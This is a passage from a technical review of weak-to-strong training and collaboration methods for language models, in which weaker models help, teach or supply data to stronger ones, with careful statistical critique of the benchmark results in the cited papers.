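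All four conditions used the same questions, so a paired test, which looks only at the questions where two conditions had different results, can be more sensitive. Even if all those questions favour the same condition, five give a p-value of 0.06 and six give 0.03, so a net difference of fewer than six questions cannot reach the usual 5% threshold. Every difference in the reasoning column is smaller than six questions. In mathematics, so are the untrained helper's loss of five questions and the Allspark helper's lead of four over the untrained one.

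Two differences in mathematics are larger. The solver got nine fewer questions right with the helper trained to solve problems alone than without it. This difference is statistically significant even in the least favourable case, but only just (p = 0.049). With twelve possible comparisons in the table, one such result could be chance. The solver got eight more questions right with the Allspark helper than with the helper trained to solve problems alone. The p-value for that difference could be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.10, depending on which questions changed between right and wrong.

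The best-supported finding is that a weak model trained to solve problems can be a poor helper for a stronger one. Such training raised the 1.7B model's mathematics score from 81.3% to 89.8%. When the 4B model worked with it, the pair also scored 89.8%, no better than the 1.7B model alone. Training the weak model to help the 4B model probably avoids most of this harm, but the results don't show that it makes the 4B model better than it is alone.

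Even these comparisons somewhat favour Allspark, because Liang and colleagues saved several versions of the helper during training and chose the one that did best with the small solver on the same questions. They also report two mathematics scores for that helper and solver, 89.8% in the main results and 119 out of 128 (93.0%) in the selection table. They don't explain the difference, which is as large as the Allspark helper's lead over the untrained one with the 4B solver.

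The helper did more for a solver of its own size. With the untrained 1.7B model as solver, it raised the mathematics score from 81.3% to 89.8%, as much as ordinary training did. Little of this gain seems to transfer to the 4B model, which had only four wrong answers left to correct.

A helper can also introduce mistakes. In one coding problem, the solver had to turn numbers up to 99 into words. It passed all 200 tests when it worked alone. When the two reasoned together, the helper wrote a list of the tens that was off by one place, the solver copied the mistake, and the program turned 99 into "eighty-nine". Liang and colleagues included coding problems in training and in the selection tests, but report overall scores only for mathematics and reasoning.

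### Larger models on ARC-AGI-2

The gains look better on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The helper was Inkling-Small, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab with 276 billion weights. Its training puzzles came from a pool of 904, and the tests used 96 others, with three attempts at each.

| Solver | Size (billions of weights) | Change with the helper |
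|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 975 | +3.5 points (78.1% to 81.6%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,000 | +11.5 points |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, medium thinking | 550 | +17.7 points |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, full thinking | 550 | +5.2 points |

Inkling's gain is the difference between its best score across four thinking settings with the helper and its best across four without it. That difference is ten more solved attempts out of 288, or about 3.5 points. Its standard error would be about 3.4 points if all the attempts were independent, and is probably larger because some attempts were at the same puzzle.

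An earlier version of the helper allows a more informative comparison, with one attempt per puzzle. Inkling scored 75.0% alone, 66.7% with an untrained helper and 76.0% with the trained one, a gain of one puzzle over working alone. As with the Qwen models in mathematics, an untrained helper lowered the score, and training restored it to about the level the solver reached alone.

Kimi and Nemotron show much larger gains, but a difference in how attempts ended could explain part of those gains. When the paired models reached the reasoning limit, the testing program ended the reasoning and prompted the solver for an answer. A solver working alone had the same total allowance but had to stop reasoning and begin its answer on its own. If it was still reasoning when the allowance ran out, it gave no answer and scored zero.

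Suppose a solver working alone reaches its reasoning limit before answering in 20 of 100 attempts, and would have been right in ten of them if the program had asked for an answer. Asking would then add ten points without any help from another model. Nemotron's results fit this explanation, since it gained most in the medium setting, where the reasoning limit was 24,576 tokens, and much less when the limit was twice as high. Kimi's results fit it less well, because it gained 11.5 points with the higher limit.

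Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they are comparing whole procedures. They do not report how often the lone solvers reached their length limit. They also tested neither a lone solver with a forced answer nor an untrained helper for Kimi and Nemotron. Either control would have made the gains much easier to interpret.

The helper might also work partly by keeping the reasoning short, which could help a solver that tends to overthink even if the helper contributes no ideas about the puzzle. In the second half of the helper's training, the reward penalized reasoning beyond 5,000 tokens. Kimi and the helper together kept 7.7% fewer tokens than Kimi alone, but the estimated cost per attempt rose by 21% because each model has to read what the other wrote.

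### GRAD: training small models to write exemplars

Gabouj, Charaf and colleagues (2025), in *GRAD*, trained models to write exemplars instead of joining in the reasoning. The helper reads the test question and writes short worked examples, within 300 tokens in total. The solver then reads these and has 256 tokens for its reasoning and answer. The reward has three parts:

Reward = 1/(1 + L) + R_acc + n/2

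L is low when the solver assigns the correct answer a high probability after its own reasoning, so the helper gets partial credit even if the solver answered wrongly. R_acc is 1 if the solver's answer is correct and complete, and 0 otherwise. The last term counts the exemplars, n, up to four. Writing four exemplars instead of two therefore adds as much reward as turning a wrong answer into a right one, but the 300-token limit leaves little room for four.

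In their main experiments, Gabouj and colleagues used the same model as helper and solver. They also gave Qwen2.5-14B exemplars written by trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights. They describe these smaller models as tuned to write for the larger one, but their appendix indicates that the same model wrote both the exemplars and the answers during training. If so, these helpers were not trained with the 14B model, just as Allspark's helpers were not trained with the strong solvers.

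The table shows the 14B model's accuracy in percent. DRAW contains algebra word problems, and the MathQA and MMLU rows cover selected subjects.

| Test | Questions | No exemplars | From trained 3B | From trained 7B | Its own, untrained | Its own, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,310 | 72.8 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 84.1 | 90.9 |
| DRAW | 200 | 30.5 | 42.5 | 47.0 | 34.0 | 40.5 |
| MathQA | 1,864 | 27.7 | 51.2 | 54.1 | 43.8 | 57.0 |
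| Basic mathematics | 90 | 58.9 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| MMLU | 810 | 48.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 59.6 | 65.3 |

Gabouj and colleagues conclude that small trained models can supply competitive exemplars, and they describe the performance loss as minimal on their conference poster. The GSM8K row appears to contradict this, since the 14B model scored 12 to 17 points lower with the small models' exemplars than with those it produced itself without training.

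But the two GSM8K figures for the small models are probably a mistake. To two decimal places they are 66.67 and 72.22, exactly the same as in the row for basic mathematics. There they make sense, as 60 and 65 correct answers out of 90. No whole number of correct answers out of 1,310 gives 66.67%; the nearest possible scores are 66.64% and 66.72%. Someone probably copied the wrong row, so the effect on GSM8K is unknown. (The paper contains at least one other mix-up. An illustration marks 36 as the wrong answer to a problem about stickers, although 36 is right, and prints the solution to a problem about newspapers as the correct one.)

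On MathQA, the small models' exemplars beat those the 14B model wrote without training by 7 and 10 points, which is far beyond sampling error on 1,864 questions. On DRAW, the 7B model's lead of 13 points is about 2.7 standard errors, and the 3B model's lead of 8.5 points is less certain. The differences in basic mathematics amount to two or three questions. On MMLU, the 3B model's exemplars were clearly worse.

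Only the small models in these comparisons were trained to write exemplars, so the effects of training and size can't be separated. After the same training, the 14B model's own exemplars worked better than the 7B model's on MathQA and MMLU, and equally well in basic mathematics. The 7B model's exemplars remained better only on DRAW, by 6.5 points, or 13 questions.

### The token limit and the meaning of "weak"

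Without exemplars, Qwen2.5-7B beat the 14B model on five of the six tests in the main experiments, so it is not the weaker model in most of them. It scored 83.9% to the 14B model's 72.8% on GSM8K, and 44.8% to 27.7% on MathQA, where even the 3B model scored 43.3%.

The 256-token limit is the likely reason. A model that writes long solutions reaches the limit before it answers, and the 14B model may simply write more. Gabouj and colleagues also found that solvers exceeded the limit less often with GRAD's exemplars than with similar problems retrieved from a database. Short exemplars may therefore help the 14B model mainly by shortening its solutions. The gain could shrink or disappear with a higher limit, just as some of the gains on ARC-AGI-2 might disappear if the lone solver had to give an answer.

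The larger solver also brought little benefit. With the 7B model's exemplars, the 14B model scored 47.0% on DRAW, 54.1% on MathQA and 57.3% on MMLU. The 7B model's best scores with its own trained exemplars were 47.0%, 54.7% and 64.2%. In basic mathematics, the 14B model answered two more questions correctly.

The 3B model in basic mathematics is a better example of a weak helper. Alone, it scored 47.8% and the 14B model scored 58.9%. With the 3B model's exemplars, the 14B model scored 66.7%, a gain of seven questions out of 90, though it did slightly better with its own untrained exemplars.

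### A helper trained on the strong solver's reactions

In *Synergistic Weak-Strong Collaboration by Aligning Preferences*, Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method called CoWeST to train a helper on how its text affected the strong solver's answers. Allspark doesn't do this, and apparently neither does GRAD. They first fine-tuned the helper, Llama-3-8B, on the task. For each training question, the helper then wrote five drafts, each with an explanation and an answer. The strong model answered the question alone and again with each draft, and an evaluator scored the results against the correct answer. Drafts that raised the score counted as good, and the rest as bad. Further training made the helper more likely to write drafts like the good ones.

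The strong model was GPT-4 for medical exam questions and for counterfactual questions, such as which horse would have won a race if the winner had lost. It was GPT-3.5 for classifying how safe a chatbot's reply is. Accuracy in percent was:

| | Counterfactuals | Medicine | Safety labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT alone, best of three prompting methods | 61.5 | 73.0 | 39.0 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B alone | 69.7 | 73.1 | 64.3 |
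| Both, with CoWeST | 75.9 | 75.1 | 68.3 |

The pair beat each of its members alone on every task. It led Llama by 6.1, 2.0 and 4.0 points on test sets of roughly 700, 4,200 and 2,000 questions, and each lead is more than two standard errors. This is stronger evidence of a real gain than the Qwen experiments with Allspark.

But the supposedly weak model was more accurate on all three tasks, by a wide margin on two of them. In safety labelling, it had probably learned from fine-tuning how that dataset separates replies that need "caution" from those that need "intervention", information GPT-3.5 had no access to. This is closer to teaching than to elicitation. It confirms that a small model can supply information a larger one lacks, but not that a model with lower accuracy on a task can help a more accurate one.

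The drafts also contain answers to the test question, and the solver's prompt describes them as coming from an "expert model". In the paper's medical example, GPT-4 without a draft named the wrong bacterium as a cause of fluid around the brain. It switched to the right one when a draft named it, and gave the wrong one when another draft did. The solver may mostly be choosing whether to accept the helper's answer. Jiao and colleagues also tried drafts containing only background knowledge, but these generally helped less than drafts with reasoning and an answer.

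### Passing on only what training changed

A weak model's text reflects both its limitations and what it learned in training. Another group of methods tries to separate the two by comparing a small model before and after training.

An early example is Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*. The frozen large model writes several possible continuations of its response. A small tuned model and its untuned version then score each continuation y of the prompt x:

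score = log π_tuned(y|x) − log π_untuned(y|x)

The large model continues from the highest-scoring continuations. Suppose the tuned model gives one continuation a probability of 2% and the untuned model gives it 1%, while both models give a second continuation 5%. The first scores higher because tuning doubled its probability, even though the tuned model still gives the second a higher probability. The large model writes every word, so the response doesn't contain the small models' clumsy phrasing or faulty arithmetic.

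On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's responses to everyday instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's, the method raised Llama-3-70B's win rate from 34.4% to 37.9% and GPT-3.5's from 16.0% to 20.1%. The small models themselves won only about 10% of the time. But following instructions is largely a matter of style and preference, so these results provide little evidence about reasoning. *W2S-AlignTree* later combined weak guidance with Monte Carlo tree search.

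Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, applied the same comparison to mathematical reasoning. Their method changes the strong model's weights, so the solver is no longer fixed. The strong model writes its own solutions, and training makes it more likely to choose the tokens that reinforcement learning had made more likely in the small model. In the ideal case, the result is:

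π*(y|x) ∝ π_S(y|x) · (π_T(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^(1/α)

Here π_S is the initial strong model, π_ref and π_T are the small model before and after its training, and α sets how close the strong model stays to π_S. This is the same kind of reweighting that Li and Liu use to describe elicitation, except that the change in the small model replaces the reward.

In the main experiment, reinforcement learning had raised a 1.5B model's score on the 2024 AIME from 28.5% to 51.3%. A 7B model already scored 56.7%. Training it to imitate the improved 1.5B model lowered its score to about 50%, while training it on the change that reinforcement learning had made to the 1.5B model raised its score to 63.1%. The second method also raised Qwen3-4B's score from 72.5% to 77.6%. On the 2025 exam, the 7B model improved by 8.3 points and Qwen3-4B by 3.2.

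The contrast with imitation is the most useful part of this result, because the same weak model raised or lowered the 7B model's score depending on what the researchers took from it. Similarly, in the Qwen experiments with Allspark, an improved weak model was still a poor partner. However, a gain of 6.4 points on a 30-question exam is only about two more correct answers per attempt.

The comparison between the two small models is also useful only for text they can judge. Feng and colleagues trained on only the first 2,000 tokens of each solution. When they used 6,000, their smallest student, Qwen3-1.7B, averaged 45.6% on the two exams, down from 48.8%. They suspect that the small models' judgments become unreliable late in a long solution, where the text looks less and less like what those models would write.

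Two related methods also train the strong model using a change in a weak model or a difference between two weak models. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds the difference between a better and a worse weak model to the strong model's predictions, then trains the strong model towards the result. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) still checks the strong model's answers during training, but uses the weak model's change to adjust how much each part of a solution counts.

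## Fine-tuning on solutions from weaker, equal and stronger models

Llama2-70b scored 18.4% on GSM8K when asked to reason step by step without examples, and 56.5% with four of Gemma-2b's solutions in its prompt. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on Gemma-2b's solutions to 7,000 training questions, it scored 29.0%, not much above Gemma-2b's own score. A model can ignore the arithmetic in a prompt example, but plain fine-tuning trains it to reproduce every solution in full, including the wrong steps.

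In fine-tuning experiments, researchers usually call the generator the *teacher* and the solver the *student*.

### Keeping the solutions on which two models agree

Yang and colleagues first trained each weak teacher on half of the training data, including the correct solutions. The teacher then solved the questions in the other half. The student received those questions without the correct answers, so it had no direct way to identify the teacher's wrong solutions.

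To filter the teacher's solutions, the researchers had Llama2-70b solve the same questions with four of those solutions in its prompt. They kept a question only if the teacher and Llama2-70b reached the same final answer. Two models rarely make the same mistake when the answer can be any number, so agreement suggests the answer is correct. With Gemma-2b as the teacher, 88% of the answers the two models agreed on were correct.

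This left two training sets with the same questions and the same final answers, one written by the teacher and one by the student. The table shows the student's GSM8K accuracy in percent after one round of training on each.

| Teacher | Teacher alone | All of the teacher's solutions | Agreed questions, teacher's solutions | Agreed questions, student's own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 25.2 | 29.0 | 42.9 | 59.2 |
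| Llama2-7b | 33.8 | 42.4 | 53.7 | 61.7 |
| Mistral-7b | 59.5 | 61.3 | 66.0 | 65.4 |

Selection helped with every teacher, most of all with the weakest. But the student did 16 points better when it trained on its own solutions than on Gemma-2b's solutions to the same questions. Correctness explains little of this gap, since GPT-4o found no errors in 73.1% of the solutions it sampled from Gemma-2b and 73.8% of those from the student. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own, and Zhao and colleagues explained their prompting results the same way. With Mistral-7b, the best of the three teachers, it made no difference whether the teacher or the student had written the solutions.

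The paper emphasizes a 27-point gain over plain imitation of Gemma-2b. The student that achieved it trained for two rounds on both kinds of solution and scored 56.0%, about the same as prompting with the four exemplars had achieved without any training. When the researchers selected the exemplars more carefully, fine-tuning on the resulting solutions added only 0.7 points to the prompted score. Most of the improvement therefore came from the prompt, and fine-tuning mainly made it permanent.

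Plain imitation failed on the harder MATH problems. After training on all 6,000 of Gemma-2b's solutions, Llama2-70b scored 10.0%, while Gemma-2b alone scored 11.6%. That gap is only eight questions out of 500, so a more informative comparison is with training on only the 644 solutions whose answers matched the answer key, which gave 15.6%. With Llama2-7b as the teacher, the published PGR values imply that Llama2-70b scored about 5.8% after plain imitation, below its zero-shot score of 7.2%. Agreement between teacher and student was also a less reliable sign of correctness on MATH, where only 46% of the answers on which Llama2-7b and the student agreed were correct.

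### Training on the weak model's errors

In a second stage, Yang and colleagues used the teacher's mistakes as examples of what to avoid. The improved student answered each question ten times, and if at least six answers matched, the researchers treated that answer as correct. They then paired the teacher's solution with one of the student's. In the roommate problem, they marked the student's solution, which gave 25, as preferred and the teacher's, which gave 15, as rejected. If the teacher had the answer they treated as correct, they marked its solution as preferred instead.

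They trained on these pairs with two methods, DPO and ORPO, which make preferred solutions more likely relative to rejected ones. On GSM8K, ORPO raised the student's score from 56.0% to 63.9% with Gemma-2b, from 62.6% to 68.2% with Llama2-7b and from 68.4% to 72.2% with Mistral-7b. The final Mistral-7b score roughly equals the ceiling from training on correct solutions, which is about 72% based on the PGR values.

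With Llama2-7b as the teacher, DPO raised the student's score by 3.6 points. To test whether the weak model was necessary, the researchers ran a control in which both solutions in each pair came from the student, and the score fell by 0.2 points. This suggests that the weak model's errors helped in a way the student's own samples did not, although the researchers report the control for only one teacher, one dataset and one training method.

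On MATH, DPO lowered the scores by 1.4 to 2.6 points, and ORPO raised them by 1.0 to 2.2 points, a gain of at most 11 questions. The results for a newer student, Llama3-70b, are also modest. In preliminary tests, Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning brought it little benefit on GSM8K and MATH, and sometimes harmed it, because prompting already brought out most of its ability. They switched to OlympicArena, where it scored 12.5% after plain imitation of Llama3-8b-instruct and 15.7% after the full two-stage method, a difference of ten questions out of 313.

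### Small teachers that have learned to reason at length

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* reports much better results from simple imitation. The students were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, none of which had special training for long reasoning. The teachers were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, already trained with reinforcement learning on MATH problems. Each student trained on a teacher's solutions to the harder part of the MATH training set, with one solution per question. The researchers compared this with applying reinforcement learning directly to the student.

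The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH test problems, in percent.

| Student | Teacher | Teacher alone | Student before training | After all solutions | After correct solutions only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.5B | 32.2 | 60.2 | 52.0 | 69.2 | 80.2 |
| 7B | 1.5B | 59.0 | 60.2 | 71.2 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| 14B | 1.5B | 59.0 | 62.2 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 80.6 |
| 14B | 7B | 77.8 | 62.2 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 80.6 |

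Several of the teachers, all of which the paper calls weak, were smaller than their students but no less accurate. The 7B teacher beat the untrained 14B student by almost 16 points. A 14B teacher that scored 80.6% on its own raised the 32B student's score from 60.4% to 83.6%, slightly more than reinforcement learning did. Averaged over the paper's five tests, the 1.5B teacher scored 30.9% and the 7B student scored 30.7% before training. Only three of the seven pairings had a teacher that was clearly less accurate than its student on average.

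Those three pairings still include gains. The 1.5B teacher was less accurate than the 14B student, yet its correct solutions raised the student's score on MATH by 13.8 points, three quarters of the gain from reinforcement learning. Correct solutions from the 0.5B teacher raised the 7B student's score by 9 points, but the teacher's full set of solutions lowered it by 8.

The gains from using a larger teacher shrank as teacher size increased. For the 32B student on MATH, replacing the 1.5B teacher with a 7B one improved the result by 11.4%, and moving from the 7B teacher to a 32B one added 0.4%.

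### Where the 94% comes from

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* reports in its abstract that weak supervision recovers close to 94% of the gains of reinforcement learning. This figure is the PGR for a single pairing on a single test, the 7B student and the 1.5B teacher on MATH, with the student's score after reinforcement learning as the ceiling: (79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0) = 20.0 / 21.2, or 94.3%. The researchers had removed every solution with a wrong answer. With all solutions included, the PGR is 57.5%.

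The formula subtracts the teacher's score, although a student's "gain" would normally be measured from its own starting score. In this pairing the choice hardly matters, since using the student's score also gives 94% (18.8 / 20.0). It matters a great deal for the 0.5B teacher, where the formula gives a recovery of 41% for training on all of the teacher's solutions, even though the student ended up worse than it began.

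On the 2023 AMC, the recovery was 117%, but that test has only 40 problems, and the lead over reinforcement learning was two problems.

Training the 7B student on correct solutions took about one twenty-fifth as long as reinforcement learning. But that comparison does not seem to include the time spent training the teachers, which had already gone through reinforcement learning in an earlier project. Filtering for correct solutions also requires an answer key, as reinforcement learning does. In effect, the method applies reinforcement learning to a small model and then trains a large one on its solutions, which could save a lot of money if several large models use the same teacher.

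### Mathematics or a way of working

A student might gain from such a teacher by learning new mathematics, or by learning to work through a problem at length and state an answer. One comparison used two teachers with similar accuracy on MATH, a 1.5B model with reasoning training (59.0%) and an ordinary Qwen2.5-32B without it (60.4%). The 7B student reached 71.2% with the small teacher's solutions and 67.2% with the large one's. On the AMC problems, the large teacher scored higher than the small one (42.5% against 27.5%), but the student scored 52.5% with the small teacher's solutions and about 40% with the large one's, which was no better than before training. Increasing the ordinary teacher's size from 1.5B to 32B did not meaningfully improve the student's results.

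The researchers also trained students only on solutions with wrong final answers. These are the averages over the five tests, in percent:

| Student and teacher | Before training | All solutions | Correct only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B and 1.5B | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| 14B and 7B | 35.9 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.3 |
| 32B and 14B | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 |

Wrong solutions produced 65% to 83% of the gain that correct ones did. (For the 7B student, the paper's averages show that the full set did better than the wrong solutions, although its text says the reverse.) A solution with a wrong answer may contain mostly sound steps, so a student could have learned some mathematics from these solutions, though not the right answers.

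The paper's example shows how little may separate a wrong solution from a right one. The problem asks for the last digit of the number of sequences of up to ten nested subsets of {1, …, 10}. In a sequence of length n, each element can enter at any of n points or never, so there are (n + 1)¹⁰ sequences of that length and 2¹⁰ + 3¹⁰ + … + 11¹⁰ in total. The teacher set this up correctly but took the last digit of 5¹⁰ to be 0 instead of 5, so its final answer was 0 when the correct answer is 5. The untrained student counted only 3¹⁰ sequences, wrote a short program with its supposed output, and answered 9. After training, the student used the teacher's method without the mistake.

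GPQA's science questions are further from the training data, which contained only mathematics. The untrained 7B student scored 14.1% on them, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its answers were probably unusable. It scored 33.3% after training on correct mathematics solutions and 35.9% after training on wrong ones. At least half of either gain could come from ending each response with one of the options. Responses also became longer. On the AMC problems, the 14B student averaged 644 tokens per response before training and 1,559 after learning from the 1.5B teacher, compared with 1,003 after reinforcement learning.

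These results suggest that the students mostly learned a way of working, but correct solutions still beat wrong ones by three to seven points in every pairing. The wrong solutions probably also came from harder questions, so correctness probably doesn't explain all of that difference. Training each student on its own long, correct solutions would have tested whether the teacher was necessary.

Feng and colleagues found the opposite in their work on Direct On-Policy Distillation, where imitating an improved 1.5B model made a 7B model worse. The difference is probably due to the student's starting point. Their 7B model already reasoned well, so it had no reasoning habits left to learn from the smaller model and could only pick up its weaknesses.

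### Failed attempts by weaker agents

An agent's failed attempt often contains a long stretch of sensible actions and one bad decision. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made use of this fact by training Llama2-13B on attempts by Llama2-7B. The tasks were online shopping in WebShop, simple experiments in ScienceWorld and household chores in ALFWorld. Both models had first learned from expert demonstrations.

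The weak agent tried each training task several times, and the environment scored every attempt. Ye and colleagues merged the attempts into a tree, where they share a branch as long as the agent takes the same actions in similar situations. Suppose the agent tries twice to buy a concealer. Both times it runs the same search and opens the same product, but it selects the requested shade only once. The tree splits at the choice of shade, which shows the student where the attempts diverged.

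They used the tree in two ways. In the first, the student trained on pairs of attempts that share a beginning, learning to prefer the better continuation. In the second, Monte Carlo tree search picked out the most successful path, and the student trained to imitate it. The table shows average reward, where 100 is a perfect score.

| Agent | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
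| Strong agent, expert demonstrations only | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Strong agent, further trained on its own attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 53.7 |
| Strong agent, pairs from the weak agent's tree | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Strong agent, best paths from the weak agent's tree | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |

The weak agent's attempts appear to have been more useful than the strong agent's own. But Ye and colleagues did not build a tree from the strong agent's attempts, so the advantage may come from the tree. Another of their experiments suggests it does. With Llama3-8B as the student on ALFWorld, randomly paired attempts raised the reward from 59.7 to 60.4, pairs from the tree raised it to 61.9, and imitating the best paths raised it to 65.7.

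Paths from better weak agents also helped more. On WebShop, Llama3-8B improved from 60.8 to 63.7 with the best paths from Llama2-7B and to 65.3 with those from Llama2-13B. More attempts per task helped only up to about six or seven. All these gains depend heavily on the environment's scores, which identify the good branches whichever agent explored them. A person supervising a stronger system would not always have such a score.

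### A teacher that supplies only answers

A student trained by reinforcement learning needs final answers to check its work against, but not written solutions. In *SwS*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a supposedly weaker teacher to provide those answers. They first identified problems the student had failed to learn during an initial round of reinforcement learning, meaning that its accuracy never reached 50% and was declining. Another model wrote new problems on the same concepts, the teacher answered them, and the student trained on them.

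Wrong answers from the teacher could do serious damage, because the student would be rewarded for reproducing them. Filtering problems by difficulty removes many of these errors. Suppose the student correctly answers 25 in six of eight attempts. If the teacher's answer is also 25, the student's measured accuracy is 75% and the problem stays. If the teacher's answer is 15, the student appears to fail all eight times, so the filter drops the problem as too hard. The filter misses a teacher's error when the student often makes the same one.

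After this training, the student improved from 13.8% to 17.5% on the 2024 AIME, where the teacher scored 7.2%. In geometry, the only MATH category where the teacher was behind, the student gained 0.7 points, from 66.8% to 67.5%. In the other six categories, the teacher led by 0.5 to 10 points and the student gained 2.8 to 11.4 points. The teacher was a specialist mathematics model and was better than its student at most of what it taught, so the experiment provides only limited evidence about weak teachers.

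The researchers also had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct do every step itself, from writing the problems to answering them. It averaged 57.8% over eight benchmarks, compared with 56.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning, but its AIME scores over 32 attempts fell by 1.8 and 4.5 points. In the main experiments, where larger or specialist models wrote and answered the problems, the 7B student gained 10.0 points on average and the 32B student gained 7.7.

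### Learning from an earlier version of oneself

The weak model can also be an earlier version of the student. In *Weak-Driven Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used such a version only to make the training task harder. The student trained throughout on correct solutions from the training data and did not imitate the earlier version.

When a model chooses its next token, it gives every candidate a raw score, called a *logit*, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Chen and colleagues mixed the scores of the two versions:

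z_mix = λ · z_strong + (1 − λ) · z_weak

They then trained the pair so that the mixture would predict the correct token. In ordinary fine-tuning, the correction against a wrong token is proportional to the probability the model gives it, so the model almost stops learning to avoid the token once that probability is tiny. Suppose there are two candidate tokens, and the strong version gives the wrong one a probability of 1% while the weak version gives it 50%. With λ at 0.5, the mixture gives it about 9%. The strong version receives only half of the mixture's correction, but that is still more than four times what it would receive if trained alone.

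Chen and colleagues also chose training examples by how the two versions differed in uncertainty. Qwen3-4B averaged 54.4% on three mathematics benchmarks after ordinary fine-tuning, 56.3% with only the choice of examples added, 58.2% with only the mixing added, and 59.9% with both.

They compared the method with two others that use the student's own output. SPIN trains a model to prefer reference solutions over its own. SSB is a form of *self-distillation*, in which a model with extra context in its prompt acts as teacher for the same model without that context. The table shows average percent accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

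| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | SPIN | SSB | Weak-Driven Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.4 | 54.1 | 55.1 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.2 | 66.6 | 66.1 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.9 | 70.3 | 70.8 | 72.8 |

Self-distillation helped all three models with mathematics. In programming, it raised Qwen3-4B's average by 3.0 points, left Qwen3-8B's unchanged and lowered Qwen2.5-3B's by 2.3. Weak-Driven Learning raised all three programming averages, by 2.4 to 4.4 points. These are single runs, and the mathematics averages give AIME the same weight as the other benchmarks, though one AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so the consistent direction across models is more convincing than any one number. As in preference training on Llama2-7b's errors, the weaker model helped through its mistakes.

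### More solutions for the same money

A weak teacher's solutions are worse one by one, but they are cheaper, so a developer with a fixed budget can have more of them. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, worked out what this is worth. The computation needed to write one token is roughly proportional to a model's number of weights, P. If both models write solutions of about the same length, equal budgets buy:

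samples from the cheap model = (P_expensive / P_cheap) × samples from the expensive model

"Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better" compared solutions from Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B. With the same compute, the smaller model could write three solutions for every one by the larger. Solutions with wrong final answers were discarded, and models were fine-tuned on the rest.

Three attempts by a smaller model can be more likely to solve a problem than one attempt by a larger model. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If the 27B model solves a hard problem 10% of the time and the 9B model 5%, ten attempts by the larger model succeed with probability 65%, and thirty by the smaller one with probability 79%. If the smaller model's rate is only 2%, its thirty attempts succeed with probability 45%, which is worse than ten by the larger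 model. With three times as many attempts, the smaller model is more likely to solve a hard problem when its success rate is more than roughly a third of the larger model's.

The drawback of this is *false positives*, solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning and so pass the answer check. On MATH, they were seven percentage points more common in the 9B model's solutions. The following example for 1,000 problems uses measured values for coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer) and the number of distinct solutions. The false-positive rates of 20% and 27% are invented, but the gap between them matches the measured one.

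| For 1,000 MATH problems | Gemma2-27B, 10 attempts each | Gemma2-9B, 30 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a correct answer | about 650 to 670 | 707 |
| Distinct solutions with a correct answer | about 5,000 | about 11,000 |
| Of these, with faulty reasoning | about 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| Of these, with sound reasoning | about 4,000 | about 8,000 |

In this example, the weaker model triples the number of faulty solutions, but it also doubles the number of sound ones and covers about 40 to 60 more problems.

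In the experiments, Gemma2-27B did 4.3% better on MATH after training on the 9B model's solutions than after training on its own, and 5.8% better when the budget allowed only three solutions per problem from the 9B model or one from the 27B. These percentages are relative, so a rise from 40.0% to 41.7% would count as 4.3%. On GSM8K, the gains were 1.2% and 1.5%. The false positives did not seem to carry over, since models trained on the 9B model's solutions used faulty reasoning about as often as those trained on the 27B model's.

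Bansal and colleagues also tested why it worked and found that both coverage and variety matter. When they kept the problems covered by thirty attempts but only one solution to each, the students did worse. The students did even worse with a single attempt per problem, which covers fewer problems.

The advantage depends on the larger number of samples and on the answer key. With only one solution per problem from each model, students of the 9B model did worse than students of the 27B model. Without the answer key, over 65% of both models' solutions had wrong answers, and about a quarter still did after a language model had screened them. Training on the 27B model's solutions worked slightly better with or without this screening. The need for an answer key matters because weak-to-strong research is largely concerned with problems for which nobody has the answers.

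If a weaker model is much cheaper, its solutions can be better training data than a stronger model's, even without an answer key to filter them. In August 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro cost 35 times as much per token as Gemini 1.5 Flash. With one attempt per problem, Pro solved 61% of the problems in MATH, while Flash solved 81% at least once in 35 attempts. Models fine-tuned on Flash's solutions did 11 to 32% better, in relative terms, than those fine-tuned on Pro's, and they stayed ahead when no answer key was used. Even five solutions per problem from Flash, at about a seventh of the price of one from Pro, made a better training set. But one attempt per problem is a very small budget for Pro, and the students were Gemma models that were probably weaker than both teachers, so this result tells us more about using a cheaper teacher than about using one weaker than the student.

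### When a stronger teacher is worse for a small student

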